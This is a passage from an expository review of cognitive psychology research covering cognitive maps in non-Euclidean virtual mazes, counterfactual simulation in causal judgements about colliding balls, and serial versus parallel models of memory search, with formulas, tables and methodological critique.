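Baumann and Mallot (2023), in *Metric information in cognitive maps*, worked out a distorted map for the original hedge maze and tested it on the original participants' shortcuts. The simplified layout shows why the map has to be distorted. If the cactus is drawn 2 metres north of the bookcase, as the wormhole route suggests, the corridor that really runs west from the cactus must run south to the bookcase. All the corridors at the cactus therefore have to turn by 90 degrees. The one that leads home then runs east for 4 metres and stops 2 metres north of home. The map has to bend or stretch somewhere to close this gap, and the best map spreads the misfit over the whole maze.

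Baumann and Mallot built the labelled graph by reducing the maze to a network, with a point at each corner and a line for each straight stretch of corridor. They labelled the lines and corners with the lengths and turns that a walker would experience, including the shortened routes through the wormholes. To predict a shortcut from the graph, they had a computer find the shortest path to the target and add up its lengths and turns.

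To obtain the map, they looked for positions on a flat surface that agreed as closely as possible with the labels. Take any two stretches of corridor that a person could walk one after the other. Let a and b be the steps on the map, as arrows, d₁ and d₂ the lengths on the labels and α the labelled turn. The misfit is

(a · b − d₁d₂ cos α)² + (a × b − d₁d₂ sin α)²

The dot product, a · b, is the product of the two lengths on the map and the cosine of the turn between them, and the cross product, a × b, uses the sine instead. If the map matches the labels, both brackets are zero. Suppose two 3-metre corridors meet at a right angle but the map shows a turn of 60°. The first bracket is 4.5 and the second is −1.2, so the misfit is about 21.7. The computer added up the misfits for the whole maze and kept moving the points until the total stopped falling. For an ordinary maze the total can fall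 to zero, which recovers the true layout, but for a wormhole maze some misfit always remains.

A shortcut on the finished map is simply the straight line from one object to another. Baumann and Mallot expected these lines to fall somewhere between the labelled graph's predictions and the true directions. Instead, they matched people's shortcuts about as well as the labelled graph did:

| | Labelled graph | Distorted map |
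|---|---|---|
| Average error, first experiment | −12.4° | −15.3° |
| Average error, second experiment | 5.7° | 2.4° |
| BIC, first experiment | 406.0 | 221.7 |
| BIC, second experiment | 425.9 | 233.7 |

Neither difference in average error was statistically significant. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) measures how poorly a model fits and adds a penalty for every adjustable number, so a lower score is better. The map scored much better, nearly all because it had fewer adjustable numbers. Baumann and Mallot counted 162 in the labelled graph and 82 in the map. With ten participants, the penalty for 80 extra numbers is 80 × ln 10, or about 184, and the scores in the first experiment differed by 184.3.

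But the numbers in the graph were measurements of the maze, and the computer calculated the map's positions from the same measurements. Baumann and Mallot did not adjust either set to match people's shortcuts, so neither model had much flexibility for the BIC to penalise. The BIC scores are therefore weak evidence that people have a map, and the near-equal errors matter more.

Even that result has a weakness, because the map theory had an extra chance to fit the data. Starting from 1,000 random arrangements, the computer settled on two maps, with total misfits of 451 and 367. Baumann and Mallot used the one with the larger misfit because it agreed better with the participants' shortcuts. If people build the map that best fits their experience of the maze, they should have the other one. The choice may be harmless, since a person could get stuck on the second-best map as the computer did.

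The fitted map does answer Warren and colleagues' argument that each object can have only one position. They had compared directions measured relative to the laboratory room. A fitted map has no north, so Baumann and Mallot measured every direction relative to the corridor where the shortcut began. In the simplified layout, someone who heads north from the bookcase and west from the cactus is not reversing their path relative to the room. But if their map shows the cactus's corridors rotated by 90 degrees, and they line the map up with whichever corridor they are in, they can believe they are going straight back.

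The dispute depends partly on how people get their bearings. Someone who relies on the corridor around them could realign the map at each object, but someone who kept track of their direction all the way from home could not do so without noticing the discrepancy or somehow compensating for it. Warren and colleagues ruled out a map that stays aligned with the room, but not one that people realign wherever they are.

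### Pointing and choosing routes

Muryy and Glennerster (2018), in *Pointing Errors in Non-Metric Virtual Environments*, tried to measure this kind of realignment. Eight people searched for coloured spheres in mazes with zero, one or three wormholes. These wormholes lengthened corridors instead of shortening them, so a path could cross itself without a visible junction. After each round, participants pointed to the spheres and the starting place.

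Muryy and Glennerster found the arrangement of spheres that best explained where each person pointed. They did this first with every direction measured relative to the room, and then with an extra rotation of 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° allowed at each sphere. In the ordinary maze, the true layout was the best explanation. With three wormholes, the rotations improved the fit more than enough to justify the added flexibility. With one wormhole, whether the rotations were justified depended on how heavily the analysis penalised the extra parameters.

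The researchers conclude that people in the three-wormhole maze had no single consistent map. Baumann and Mallot's approach suggests another reading, in which people had one map with some corridors turned the wrong way, and lined it up with the corridor they were in. Everyone in the three-wormhole maze also realised that it was impossible, so they may have stopped trying to form a map. The participants in the hedge maze had little reason to stop trying.

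In *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments*, Muryy and Glennerster (2021) used the same mazes to study how people choose routes. Fourteen people collected the four spheres in the same order five times, then in three new orders. Muryy and Glennerster tried to predict each person's turn at every junction in the new searches. In the shortest-distance model, a person estimates the length of each route, with larger errors for longer routes, and takes the one that seems shorter. In the rewarded-choice model, a person tends to repeat turns that have previously led to the same sphere.

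The rewarded-choice model starts by giving every exit from a junction the same probability. Each time a turn leads to the target, its probability changes from p to

(p + α) / (1 + α)

where α is how quickly the person learns, and the probabilities of the other exits shrink to match. If there are three exits and α is 0.7, one success raises the probability of a turn from 33% to 61%, and a second raises it to 77%.

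In the ordinary maze, the shortest-distance model predicted people's turns better, by a Bayes factor of about 10²⁶. In the three-wormhole maze, the rewarded-choice model predicted them better, by a factor of about 10³⁶. People seem to rely on past success when they can't keep track of distances. That fits the idea that people store a graph of the maze and add lengths to it as they learn. But Muryy and Glennerster accept that they did not design the task to distinguish a graph from a map.

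The wormholes also made the corridors longer and more winding, so the maze's complexity, rather than its impossible geometry, may have changed people's strategy. Each session began with the ordinary maze and ended with the three-wormhole maze, so tiredness or confusion with the earlier mazes could also have contributed. Muryy and Glennerster suggest comparing impossible mazes with equally complex ordinary ones, and predict that people will choose routes in the same way in both until they know the mazes well.

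Comparing the two tasks is more relevant to the map theory. In the ordinary maze, people who took efficient routes also tended to point accurately (a correlation of 0.43). In the wormhole mazes, the correlation almost disappeared. If people used one map for both tasks, a bad map should have made them worse at both. But the route-choice results suggest they could still have used a map for pointing and remembered turns for walking.

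In *Probing the Invariant Structure of Spatial Knowledge*, Ericson and Warren (2020) used three virtual hedge mazes that varied particular geometric properties to compare the Euclidean map and the labelled graph with two other theories. In one, people remember which regions are next to each other, and in the other, they remember whatever geometric properties stay constant while they learn. Ericson and Warren again favoured the labelled graph.

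### Two rooms in the same space

The most recent experiment suggests the opposite. In *Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments*, McAvan and McNamara (2026) had 64 people learn the positions of eight objects in two virtual rooms connected by a hallway. For half of them, the rooms were side by side. For the other half, each room was half a metre longer and the two overlapped by a metre in the middle. Some objects in the left-hand room were therefore to the right of objects in the right-hand room.

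Participants explored for five minutes, walked to each object, and then, once the objects had disappeared, walked to where each had been. When the rooms overlapped, they took slightly longer to reach the visible objects (10.1 seconds on average, against 8.8) but remembered the positions just as well, to within about a third of a metre. Nobody mentioned the overlap when asked what they had noticed about the space.

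Participants then arranged the objects on a floor plan at a desktop computer. Those who had walked through overlapping rooms produced plans that matched the ordinary layout better than the one they had experienced. On average, the ordinary layout explained 86% of the variation in where they put the objects, and the overlapping layout explained 75%. In the overlapping rooms, each set of four objects formed a rectangle with a length-to-width ratio of 1.31, but participants drew it with a ratio of 0.95, the same as in the ordinary rooms. McAvan and McNamara conclude that people had forced the impossible space into an incorrect Euclidean map rather than forming a flexible graph of it.

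This is good evidence that people assume rooms don't overlap, but it is less direct evidence about whether they use a map or a labelled graph. The wormhole maze had no consistent set of positions, whereas here each object had a single real position on the floor and only the walls were impossible. A person with an excellent Euclidean map could therefore have placed all eight objects correctly. A person with a labelled graph might also have placed the rooms side by side if they remembered the hallway only roughly. The plan on the screen had just enough floor space for two square rooms, which may have encouraged people to draw them.

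The pointing results are also hard to explain with a single wrong map. Participants imagined standing at one object, facing another and pointing to a third. Their average error was 17° after learning the ordinary rooms and 45° after learning the overlapping ones, rising to 82° on the questions where the two layouts gave nearly opposite answers. On those questions, someone who consistently used the ordinary layout should have been wrong by close to 180°, and someone pointing at random by 90° on average. So people may have drawn a tidy map when asked for one but not relied on it to point.

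### A maze that could decide

Most of these disagreements arise because supporters of the map theory can choose the map's distortions after seeing the results. Researchers could prevent this by calculating the best-fitting map and committing to its predictions before anyone enters the maze. They could also use Widdowson and Wang's drawing task to find out whether each participant tends to preserve lengths or angles, and calculate a separate map for each participant. The maze would need to make the map and the labelled graph predict clearly different shortcuts, since the same person's shortcuts in the hedge maze typically varied by about 30°.

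Another test would work for any flat map, however distorted, because the angles of a triangle on a flat surface add up to 180°. In the simplified layout, a person with a labelled graph standing at home would point north to the cactus and west to the bookcase, which are 90° apart. At the bookcase, home is to the east and the cactus to the north, so the angle is again 90°. At the cactus, home is to the south and the bookcase to the west, which makes a third right angle and a total of 270°. It doesn't matter how the person lines up their map at each place, because turning the map doesn't change the angle between two directions.

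Participants would need to stand at each of the three places and point to the other two without moving in between. If single directions vary independently by 30° and each person gives every direction 12 times, chance would shift their total by about 21°, so a difference of 90° should be clear even for one person. Muryy and Glennerster's participants pointed from each sphere to all the others, so data suitable for a first attempt already exist. But the participants in the three-wormhole maze knew it was impossible, so a new maze should be subtle enough to escape notice, and the researchers should ask afterwards whether anyone noticed.

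A total well above 180° would not by itself rule out a consistent map, because people might have one and misread it. Baumann and Mallot raise this possibility to explain why people give different distances for the same journey in opposite directions. The same participants should therefore also learn an ordinary maze with corridors of similar length and the same number of turns. If their angles add up to about 180° there and far more in the wormhole maze, misreading becomes an unlikely explanation. The result would still not rule out a map on a curved surface, since a triangle on a globe with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator can have three right angles.

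## Judging causes when only what would have happened is changed

Researchers who study causal judgement can keep every event the same and change only what would have happened otherwise, whereas in the wormhole mazes, researchers changed what people experienced as they walked.

Suppose billiard ball A hits billiard ball B, and B rolls through a gate. Most people can easily say whether A caused B to go through, and two main theories explain how. According to process theories, people judge the cause from what actually happened, such as the contact between the balls and the force that passed from one to the other. According to counterfactual theories, they compare what happened with what would have happened if A had not been there. This is the second sense of "counterfactual", a thought about an alternative to what happened.

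In 2007 the psychologist Phillip Wolff worked out a precise process theory called force dynamics. The theory describes an agent, a patient that the agent acts on, and an end state. The agent causes the patient to reach the end state if the patient had no tendency to go there, the agent's force and the patient's own force pointed in different directions, and the patient got there. In one example, a small boat is crossing a pool when fans at the side blow it into a cone that it wasn't heading for. The fans caused the boat to hit the cone. If the boat was already heading for the cone and the fans blew from behind, they only enabled it to get there. People can use the same forces to work out what the boat would have done without the fans, but in this theory they can identify the cause without doing so.

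The two theories usually agree because a ball at rest stays at rest until something pushes it, so the ball that supplied the force is also the ball without which it would not have moved. The same is true of a stone that breaks a window.

*A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events* (Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2009 experiment that tried to separate the theories using a toy train that knocks down a house of cards. A person either pushed the train or opened a gate that would have stopped it. This made no difference to how strongly participants judged the person's action to be a cause. It mattered much more whether a second train, approaching from the other side, would have knocked the house down anyway. But participants could see the second train, so the versions differed in what happened as well as in what would have happened.

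### Removing the first ball

Gerstenberg and colleagues turned the counterfactual theory into a computational one, the counterfactual simulation model. When there is only one possible cause, the model's prediction depends on a single probability:

P(A made the difference) = P(e′ ≠ e | S, remove A)

Here e is the actual outcome, S is everything that happened in the scene, and e′ is the outcome when A is taken out. The model assumes that people estimate this probability with a rough mental version of the physics software in video games. They imagine B carrying on without A and see whether it reaches the gate. Nobody can do this perfectly, so the model turns B by a small random angle at every step after the moment the balls would have met. It repeats the simulation many times and counts how often the outcome differs from e.

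In an invented clip, ball A knocks ball B off course, but B bounces off a wall and rolls through the gate. A brick stands elsewhere in the scene, and neither ball touches it. The table gives invented counts for 1,000 simulations with A removed and the brick in three different places.

| | Brick across B's original path | Brick at the edge of the path | Brick out of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| B goes through | 30 | 400 | 940 |
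| B misses | 970 | 600 | 60 |
| Probability that A made the difference | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Force and contact in the actual event | Same | Same | Same |

On a scale from 0 to 100, the model predicts ratings of about 97, 60 and 6 for the statement that A caused B to go through. A theory based only on the actual movements and forces predicts the same rating for all three. If B had missed the gate, the question would be whether A prevented it from going through, and the prediction would depend on the number of simulations in which B went through.

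### The same collision with a different brick

In a preliminary study, 41 people watched 18 collisions and judged whether B would have gone through without A. Another 41 judged whether A had caused B to go through or prevented it from doing so. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.96. But every clip showed a different collision, so some property of the collisions might have explained both sets of ratings.

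The next experiment removed this possibility. Gerstenberg and colleagues showed 82 people 18 clips, including five pairs in which the balls moved in exactly the same way. In some pairs, a brick would have blocked ball B's original path in one clip but not in the other. Other pairs had a teleporter that worked only on B and was on in one clip and off in the other, with a red cross showing when it was off. When on, it would have carried B to a spot from which it would roll into the gate. The teleporter gives the cleaner comparison because only the cross differs between the two clips.

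Ratings differed sharply within the pairs. People said that A had caused B to go through the gate when the brick would have stopped B without A, but mostly said that it had not when B would have gone through anyway. Judgements of prevention followed the same pattern, and switching the teleporter had the same kind of effect as moving the brick. Whether B went through the middle of the gate or barely made it through made little or no difference.

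People's average judgements of what would have happened correlated at 0.95 with their causal judgements. The simulations predicted the causal judgements nearly as well (0.92), although Gerstenberg and colleagues had set the amount of noise using only the judgements of what would have happened. The best setting was 0.9° per step. If the errors build up at 30 steps a second, B's direction is typically about 7° off after two seconds, which is enough to make a near miss uncertain while leaving a wide miss fairly clear. Without noise, the simulations predicted people's judgements of what would have happened less well (0.86 instead of 0.96).

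Neither ball touches the brick, so it exerts no force on B in either clip. A defender of force dynamics could answer that the brick still takes away B's tendency to reach the gate. But if that tendency depends on a brick B never meets, "tendency" means what B would have done without A, which is the counterfactual theory. Wolff and colleagues had already moved in this direction in 2010 to explain omissions, such as failing to water a plant, in which the person exerts no force. They introduced a "virtual force", one that would have existed if things had been different. They still held that people can judge simple causes without counterfactuals, and the matched clips are strong evidence against that. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) also applies the simulation model to omissions.

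The experiment is less clear about whether people would have thought about alternatives without prompting. Every participant judged both causes and what would have happened without A, in separate blocks. The correlation between the two kinds of judgement was 0.99 among those who judged what would have happened first, and 0.92 among those who judged causes first. The first group had also watched each clip again with A removed, so they already knew what would have happened when they judged causes.

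The groups differed most in three clips where B went through the gate and would have done so anyway. People who judged causes first gave A somewhat more credit in these clips. They may have been less sure what would have happened, or given A some credit just for hitting B. Even so, this group's ratings closely followed what would have happened, although the instructions for the causal judgements didn't mention alternatives.

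### Where people look before they answer

Ratings show what people conclude but give only indirect evidence of how they got there. MIT News notes that earlier studies of this kind of simulation had to rely on people's own reports. In *Eye-tracking causality* (2017), Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues recorded people's eye movements as they watched clips of 18 collisions without bricks or teleporters. Three groups each answered a different question about every clip: whether A caused or prevented the outcome, whether B would have gone through the gate without A, or how close B came to the middle of the gate or how badly it missed. They tested 40 people and analysed the ten in each group with the least missing data.

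The researchers counted how often participants' eyes jumped ahead to the path that B would have taken without A. They included only eye movements before the collision, because afterwards a participant looking at that path might just be looking at A.

| Question | Eye movements towards B's path without A |
|---|---|
| Did A cause or prevent the outcome? | 23% |
| Would B have gone through without A? | 22% |
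| How close was the actual outcome? | 6% |

The people judging causes weren't told to imagine A's absence, but they looked at B's alternative path as often as those asked about it directly. The low figure for the third group suggests that people don't work out what would have happened every time they see a collision. Asking them about a cause is enough to make them do it.

A second analysis covered each clip from the start until B reached the gate or the wall. It used each gaze position to estimate whether the person was looking at a ball, at where a ball was going, or at where it would have gone without the other ball. People judging causes looked along B's alternative path more when it would have brought B close to the edge of the gate, which is where a simulation would be most useful. The model also better fitted the causal ratings of people who looked along this path more, with a correlation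 of 0.79. But that figure comes from ten people, so the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.3 and 0.95.

Some of these looks may have come from following A rather than simulating B, because in many clips A rolled off along much the same path that B would have taken. Someone judging A's role has a reason to follow A that someone judging only where B ended up lacks, and people in the first two groups did look more at where A was going. The second analysis could not always distinguish these looks from simulations of B, and people can also anticipate A's path before the collision. But following A would not easily explain why people looked more often when B would have come close to the edge of the gate.

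Looks before the collision also raise a question of timing, because nothing has happened yet that could be imagined otherwise. The person is predicting the future, which is usually called a hypothetical. Gerstenberg and colleagues reply that people knew what question was coming, so they worked out in advance where B would go, when they could see its path most clearly. They could then compare that prediction with what happened.

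In *What would have happened?*, Gerstenberg (2022) tested whether an early prediction was enough to explain causal judgements. A block in front of the gate moved during some clips, so a sensible prediction could turn out to be wrong. Fifty people made hypothetical judgements, 60 judged afterwards what would have happened without A, and 67 judged causes. The causal ratings correlated at 0.99 with the judgements made afterwards but at only 0.24 with the hypothetical ones. There were only eight clips, but the difference is very large. People may start simulating before the collision, but they evidently revise the answer when the block moves. In later eye-tracking research, people thinking back over what had caused an outcome also made eye movements consistent with simulating alternatives.

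### When either ball would have been enough

The simplest counterfactual theory has a well-known problem. Suppose that Billy and Suzy throw stones that hit a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so the theory implies that neither throw caused it to break. Most people would say that both did. Process theories also imply that both did, because both stones delivered force to the bottle.

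Gerstenberg and colleagues responded by adding tests to the model. The original test is whether the outcome would have been different without the ball. The second is whether slightly nudging the ball's starting position changes when or where the target reaches the gate, which shows whether the ball affected how the outcome happened. The third shows whether the ball was sufficient, meaning that it would have made the difference even with the other possible cause removed. They also proposed testing robustness, which is whether the ball would still have made the difference if the other ball had started somewhere slightly different. In their clips, robustness was almost indistinguishable from the original test (a correlation of 0.93), so they left it out when fitting the ratings.

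They tested the larger model with 32 clips in which two balls could affect a third, the target. One group of 80 people judged what the target would have done without one of the balls, and 41 others rated how responsible each ball was for the outcome. The fitted formula for a ball's responsibility was

rating = 11.0 + d × (29.0w + 25.3h + 32.0s)

where w is the probability that the outcome would have been different without the ball, h is 1 if the nudge changes how the target arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and s is the probability that the ball was sufficient. The number d is the probability that removing the ball would have changed anything about the target's arrival, including its exact time and place. A ball that changed nothing gets only the baseline of 11.

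The table shows the results of this formula, and of the fitted version that uses only w, for four of the situations. In double prevention, one ball knocks away another that would have blocked the target, but never affects the target's movement.

| Ball | w | h | s | Rating from w alone | Rating from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two balls that were both needed | 0.88 | 1 | 0.12 | 69 | 66 |
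| One of two balls that were each enough | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 31 | 68 |
| The ball that hit the target just before another would have | 0.23 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 75 |
| The ball that arrived too late | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 11 |
| The ball that cleared the way in double prevention | 0.79 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 32 |

People gave similarly high ratings in the first two situations, as the larger model predicts. Across all the clips, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.61 for w alone, 0.82 with h added and 0.87 with all three. The improvement was greater than the extra adjustable numbers alone would be expected to produce.

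In cases of double prevention, some people gave the ball that cleared the way almost no responsibility, while others rated it highly. Gerstenberg and colleagues explain this by supposing that people give the tests different weights. The first group would care mainly about how the target moved, which the ball didn't affect, and the second about whether the target got through, which depended on the ball. This is plausible, but the researchers chose the weights to fit the ratings. The explanation would be more convincing if the weights fitted to a person's ratings of one set of clips predicted that person's ratings of another.

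To test whether people could be judging causes only from what happened, Gerstenberg and colleagues also built a rival model from psychologist Peter White's list of clues to causation. The model used ten features of the actual event, such as each ball's speed and whether it touched the target, and reached a correlation of 0.77. By far the most important feature was whether force had passed from the ball to the target, directly or through the other ball. Gerstenberg and colleagues point out that this feature is identical to h.

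Imagining a small nudge and noticing a chain of contacts give the same value of h in every clip, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. The results are good evidence that people consider both how an outcome came about and whether it would have happened anyway, but they don't show that people judge how it came about by imagining an alternative. A process theorist could accept the whole formula and say that one of its three terms describes a process.

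The larger model also doesn't fully explain how people judge the ball that gets there first. People gave it nearly the maximum rating and gave the late ball nearly zero, but the formula gives 75 and 11. It marks the first ball down because the late ball would have sent the target through anyway. Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that people ignore a spare cause, such as the late ball, which would remove this reason for a lower rating. People don't ignore every object that had no effect, since they clearly took the unused brick into account, so the suggestion doesn't extend to potential obstacles. Gerstenberg and colleagues proposed it to fit results they already had, and they regard the problem as unsolved.

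### Simulation and shortcuts

The matched clips show that people take account of what would have happened, but not that they simulate physics to do so. In the simplest clips, B would have rolled in a straight line if A had been absent, so a person need only extend the line and see whether it meets the gate or the brick. Someone unsure of the line's direction would make much the same judgements as the noisy simulations predict. To account for the teleporter, they would only have to learn a rule about where the line continued.

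In a separate study that Gerstenberg and colleagues describe, people judged how responsible one block was for keeping the others on a table. Their judgements closely matched other people's predictions of how many blocks would fall if that one were removed. Models based on visible features, such as the height of the tower, predicted the judgements less well. With three balls, simulations predicted people's judgements of what would have happened fairly well (a correlation of 0.86), but they needed more than twice as much noise as with two. In one clip, people thought that the target would probably have got past another ball, although it rarely did in the simulations.

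People also form an impression of a cause almost immediately when they see one ball launch another. Wolff and Shepard showed people an animation in which someone hits a fire hydrant just as the lights of a town go out. Nearly everyone said they had briefly felt that the blow caused the blackout, but most said they ultimately concluded otherwise. A fast impression could explain why people give some credit to contact even when the outcome would have been the same without it.

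Lu, Bechlivanidis and Gerstenberg's *Causal judgments in complex situations* (2026) tested how people judge causes when a scene is too crowded to simulate easily. Simulation is hard because a small error about one collision grows with each later collision, and people can follow only a handful of moving objects at once. Contact is easier to judge, because a person only needs to notice whether a chain of collisions connected A to B. The researchers made 20 clips with two to twelve balls, all ending with B going through the gate. One group of 50 people judged whether B would have gone through without A, a second judged whether A influenced how B went through, and a third judged whether A caused B to go through.

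As the number of balls rose from two to twelve, certainty about what would have happened fell from 90 to 62 and certainty about influence fell from 87 to 78, on a scale from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (completely sure). The influence judgements alone predicted the causal judgements almost as well (a correlation of 0.935) as both sets together (0.941). The correlation was only 0.81 when the judgements about what would have happened were used alone.

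As the number of balls grew, people also gave increasingly similar answers to the first two questions, although the two properties were not related in this way in the clips. Apparently, when people can't work out what B would have done without A, they answer by checking whether A had any contact with it. This weakens one kind of evidence for the simulation model, because judgements of causes and judgements of what would have happened could match closely if people base both on contact. The matched pairs avoid this problem because the contact is the same in both clips.

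Lu and colleagues suggest that people may shift from simulation to simpler ways of tracking force as scenes become more complex. This fits the results, but there were only four clips for each number of balls, and people gave more weight to influence even in the simpler clips. A stronger test would use matched pairs of crowded clips that differ only in where a brick stands. If people judged the cause differently in the two clips of a pair, they could not be relying on contact alone.

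People also differed widely in ways the averages don't show. The combination of both kinds of judgement fitted the group best, but it best described only nine of the 50 people who judged causes. Judgements of influence alone best described 29, and judgements of what would have happened without A best described the other 12.

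## Searching memory one item at a time or all at once

When someone checks whether a digit is among those they have just memorised, psychologists can't use eye movements as clues to the process, as they can when someone judges a collision, so they have relied mainly on how long the answer takes. In a serial search, the person compares the test digit with one memorised digit at a time. In a parallel search, they begin all the comparisons at once, although some may finish before others.

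### Thirty-eight milliseconds per digit

In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, Sternberg (1966) showed eight students between one and six different digits, each for 1.2 seconds. After a two-second delay and a warning signal, a test digit appeared. The students pulled one lever if it was among the memorised digits and another if it was not. They responded quickly and made errors on only 1.3% of the trials.

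Each extra digit in memory added about the same amount to the average reaction time:

reaction time = 397 + 37.9 × number of digits (in milliseconds)

The formula gives 435 milliseconds for one digit and 624 for six, and a straight line accounted for 99.4% of the variation in the averages. In a second experiment, six students kept the same set of one, two or four digits for many trials in a row. The slope was almost identical, at 38.3 milliseconds per digit, so practice with a particular set didn't seem to speed up the search.

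Sternberg concluded that people search serially. On this account, the slope is the time for one comparison, and the 397 milliseconds is the time for everything that doesn't depend on the number of digits, such as seeing the test digit and pulling the lever. The search would run at 25 to 30 digits a second, about four times as fast as people can say digits silently.

Sternberg also concluded that people keep searching after they have found the digit. Someone who stopped at a match would need an average of 3.5 comparisons to find one of six digits, but all six to establish that a digit was absent. The line for "yes" answers would then have half the slope of the line for "no" answers, but the two slopes were about equal. Sternberg suggested that checking whether a match has occurred might be slow and interrupt the search, in which case it would be quicker to finish all the comparisons and check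 once.

He also considered parallel searches. Suppose that each comparison takes 40 milliseconds on average, with random variation, and that extra comparisons don't slow one another down. The search still takes longer with more digits, because the person has to wait for the slowest comparison. If the times follow an exponential distribution, which has many short times and a few long ones, the average for s digits is

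40 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/s)

This gives 40 milliseconds for one digit, 60 for two, 73 for three and 98 for six. The second digit adds 20 milliseconds and the sixth adds less than 7, so the line flattens. Slower comparisons would make the line steeper but still curved. Sternberg also applied a mathematical upper limit on how fast the times could rise in any parallel search with independent comparisons, and the students' times rose faster than this limit.

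### A parallel search with the same times

That argument leaves out parallel searches in which the comparisons share a limited capacity. The psychologist James Townsend showed that such a search can produce exactly the same times as a serial one. His *A note on the identifiability of parallel and serial processes* (1971) summarises results for systems with exponentially distributed times.

Let v be the total capacity, measured as the average number of comparisons completed per millisecond. If n comparisons are unfinished, each gets an equal share and proceeds at a rate of v/n. The probability that one of them is still unfinished after a further t milliseconds is e^(−vt/n). The probability that all n are unfinished is

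(e^(−vt/n))ⁿ = e^(−vt)

Because n cancels, the wait for the next completion has the same distribution however many comparisons are running. A single comparison in a serial search that runs at rate v has this distribution too. When a comparison finishes, the others divide its share among themselves. Exponential processes are also memoryless, so a comparison's expected remaining time doesn't depend on how long it has been running. The same calculation therefore applies after each completion.

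For three digits and a capacity of one comparison every 40 milliseconds, the search goes as follows:

| Comparisons unfinished | Average time each would need at its current rate | Average wait for the next completion | Average step in a serial search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 ms | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| 2 | 80 ms | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| 1 | 40 ms | 40 ms | 40 ms |

Both searches take 120 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 69 milliseconds from trial to trial, and every other feature of their times also matches. If the serial search takes the digits in random order, each order in which the comparisons could finish has the same probability in both searches. This match is more complete than the one between the distorted map and the labelled graph's shortcuts, because no amount of extra timing data from the same task would separate the two searches.

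In this model, search time rises in a straight line with the number of digits only because finished comparisons pass their capacity to the rest. If each of the three comparisons kept its original share, the search would take 220 milliseconds instead of 120, and the line would curve upwards.

Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, argues that response times that rise in a straight line with the number of items are primarily evidence of limited capacity, which could come from either kind of search. A flat line is much better evidence for a parallel search, because a serial searcher would have to speed up each comparison in proportion to the number of items. He objects to calling a search serial merely because that seems simpler, since other researchers soon forget that the label was a convention. The serial explanation is also not always simpler. When practice turns a rising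 line into a nearly flat one, it is a smaller change for a parallel search to gain capacity than for a serial search to become parallel.

One alternative is to show several items that are all targets and ask people to respond as soon as they find one. A serial searcher finds a target on the first comparison, so extra targets make no difference. In many parallel searches, extra targets help because any one of the comparisons might finish early. White and Palmer found that a second target helped people detect a colour but did not help them recognise words or their meanings. They take this as consistent with people processing two colours in parallel and the meanings of two words serially.

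However, Townsend's shared-capacity search also gains nothing from extra targets, because the first comparison finishes after an average of 40 milliseconds whether one target is present or five. The result for colour therefore rules out more theories than the result for words. White (2026) includes fixed-capacity parallel models among those to test, and treats serial processing as an extreme case of limited capacity.

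Another test uses brief displays. People see five items together for 200 milliseconds, or one after another for 40 milliseconds each. A serial processor can spend about 40 milliseconds on each item in either case. A parallel processor with ample capacity can spend 200 milliseconds on each item when they appear together, but only 40 when they appear separately. Townsend reports that experiments of this type favoured parallel processing. This inference assumes that the rapid succession of displays doesn't itself disrupt a serial processor. It also concerns visible items, which people may handle differently from digits in memory.

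### Slowing two comparisons separately

Townsend and Georgie Nozawa published a more general method, the double factorial design, in 1995. The experimenter keeps the number of items constant, finds one change that slows only the first of two processes and another that slows only the second, and tests people with neither change, each change alone, and both. This avoids having to infer the type of search from how response times rise as items are added.

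Let S(t) be the probability that a person has not yet responded t milliseconds after the test item appears. Mathematicians call this the survivor function. The subscripts show the speed of the two processes, with L for low and H for high. The survivor interaction contrast is

SIC(t) = [S_LL(t) − S_LH(t)] − [S_HL(t) − S_HH(t)]

The first bracket measures the delay in responses caused by slowing the second process when the first is slow. The second bracket measures this delay when the first process is fast. The contrast is the difference between the two brackets at each moment.

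| Type of search | Survivor interaction contrast | Contrast in average times |
|---|---|---|
| Serial, stopping after one comparison | Zero throughout | Zero |
| Serial, completing both | Negative, then equally positive | Zero |
| Parallel, stopping when one finishes | Positive throughout | Positive |
| Parallel, completing both | Negative throughout | Negative |
| Parallel, with the evidence pooled before a decision | Briefly negative, then more strongly positive | Positive |

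The negative sign for a parallel search that completes both comparisons follows from a short calculation. Let F_L and F_H be the probabilities that a slow and a fast comparison have finished by time t. If the comparisons are independent and otherwise alike, the probability that both have finished is the product of the two separate probabilities. Putting these products into the contrast gives

SIC(t) = −(F_H − F_L)²

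A square can't be negative, so the contrast can't be positive at any time, whatever the shape of the distribution.

Suppose comparison times are exponentially distributed, with an average of 40 milliseconds for a fast comparison and 80 for a slow one. For a serial search that completes both comparisons, the contrast is about −0.04 after 40 milliseconds and +0.01 after 200. For an independent parallel search, the corresponding figures are −0.06 and −0.006. The slower responses therefore distinguish the two searches, because the contrast there is positive for the serial search and negative for the parallel one.

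Gondan, in *Interaction contrasts for choice responses*, describes the assumptions behind these signatures as fairly weak. One is that slowing a process makes it less likely to have finished at every moment, not merely later on average. The other is selective influence, which means that each manipulation affects the time of only one process. Selective influence is an auxiliary assumption, and a great deal depends on it, as the average times in the same example show:

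| Search that completes both comparisons | Both fast | One slow | Both slow | Contrast in averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 80 ms | 120 ms | 160 ms | 0 ms |
| Parallel, independent | 60 ms | 93 ms | 120 ms | −7 ms |
| Parallel, sharing capacity and passing it on | 80 ms | 120 ms | 160 ms | 0 ms |

The shared-capacity search again looks serial. Two comparisons that need 40 and 80 milliseconds at full capacity take 120 milliseconds in total however the capacity is divided between them, provided that none is wasted. This doesn't contradict Townsend and Nozawa's result, which assumes selective influence. The search violates that assumption because slowing one comparison delays the moment when the other gets the full capacity, which changes both finishing times.

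The same design can distinguish this search from a serial one if people may respond as soon as either comparison finishes. No capacity has moved from one comparison to the other by then, so the contrast is positive, while for a serial search it is zero. In the example, the contrast in average times would be about 13 milliseconds.

### Two nonsense words in memory

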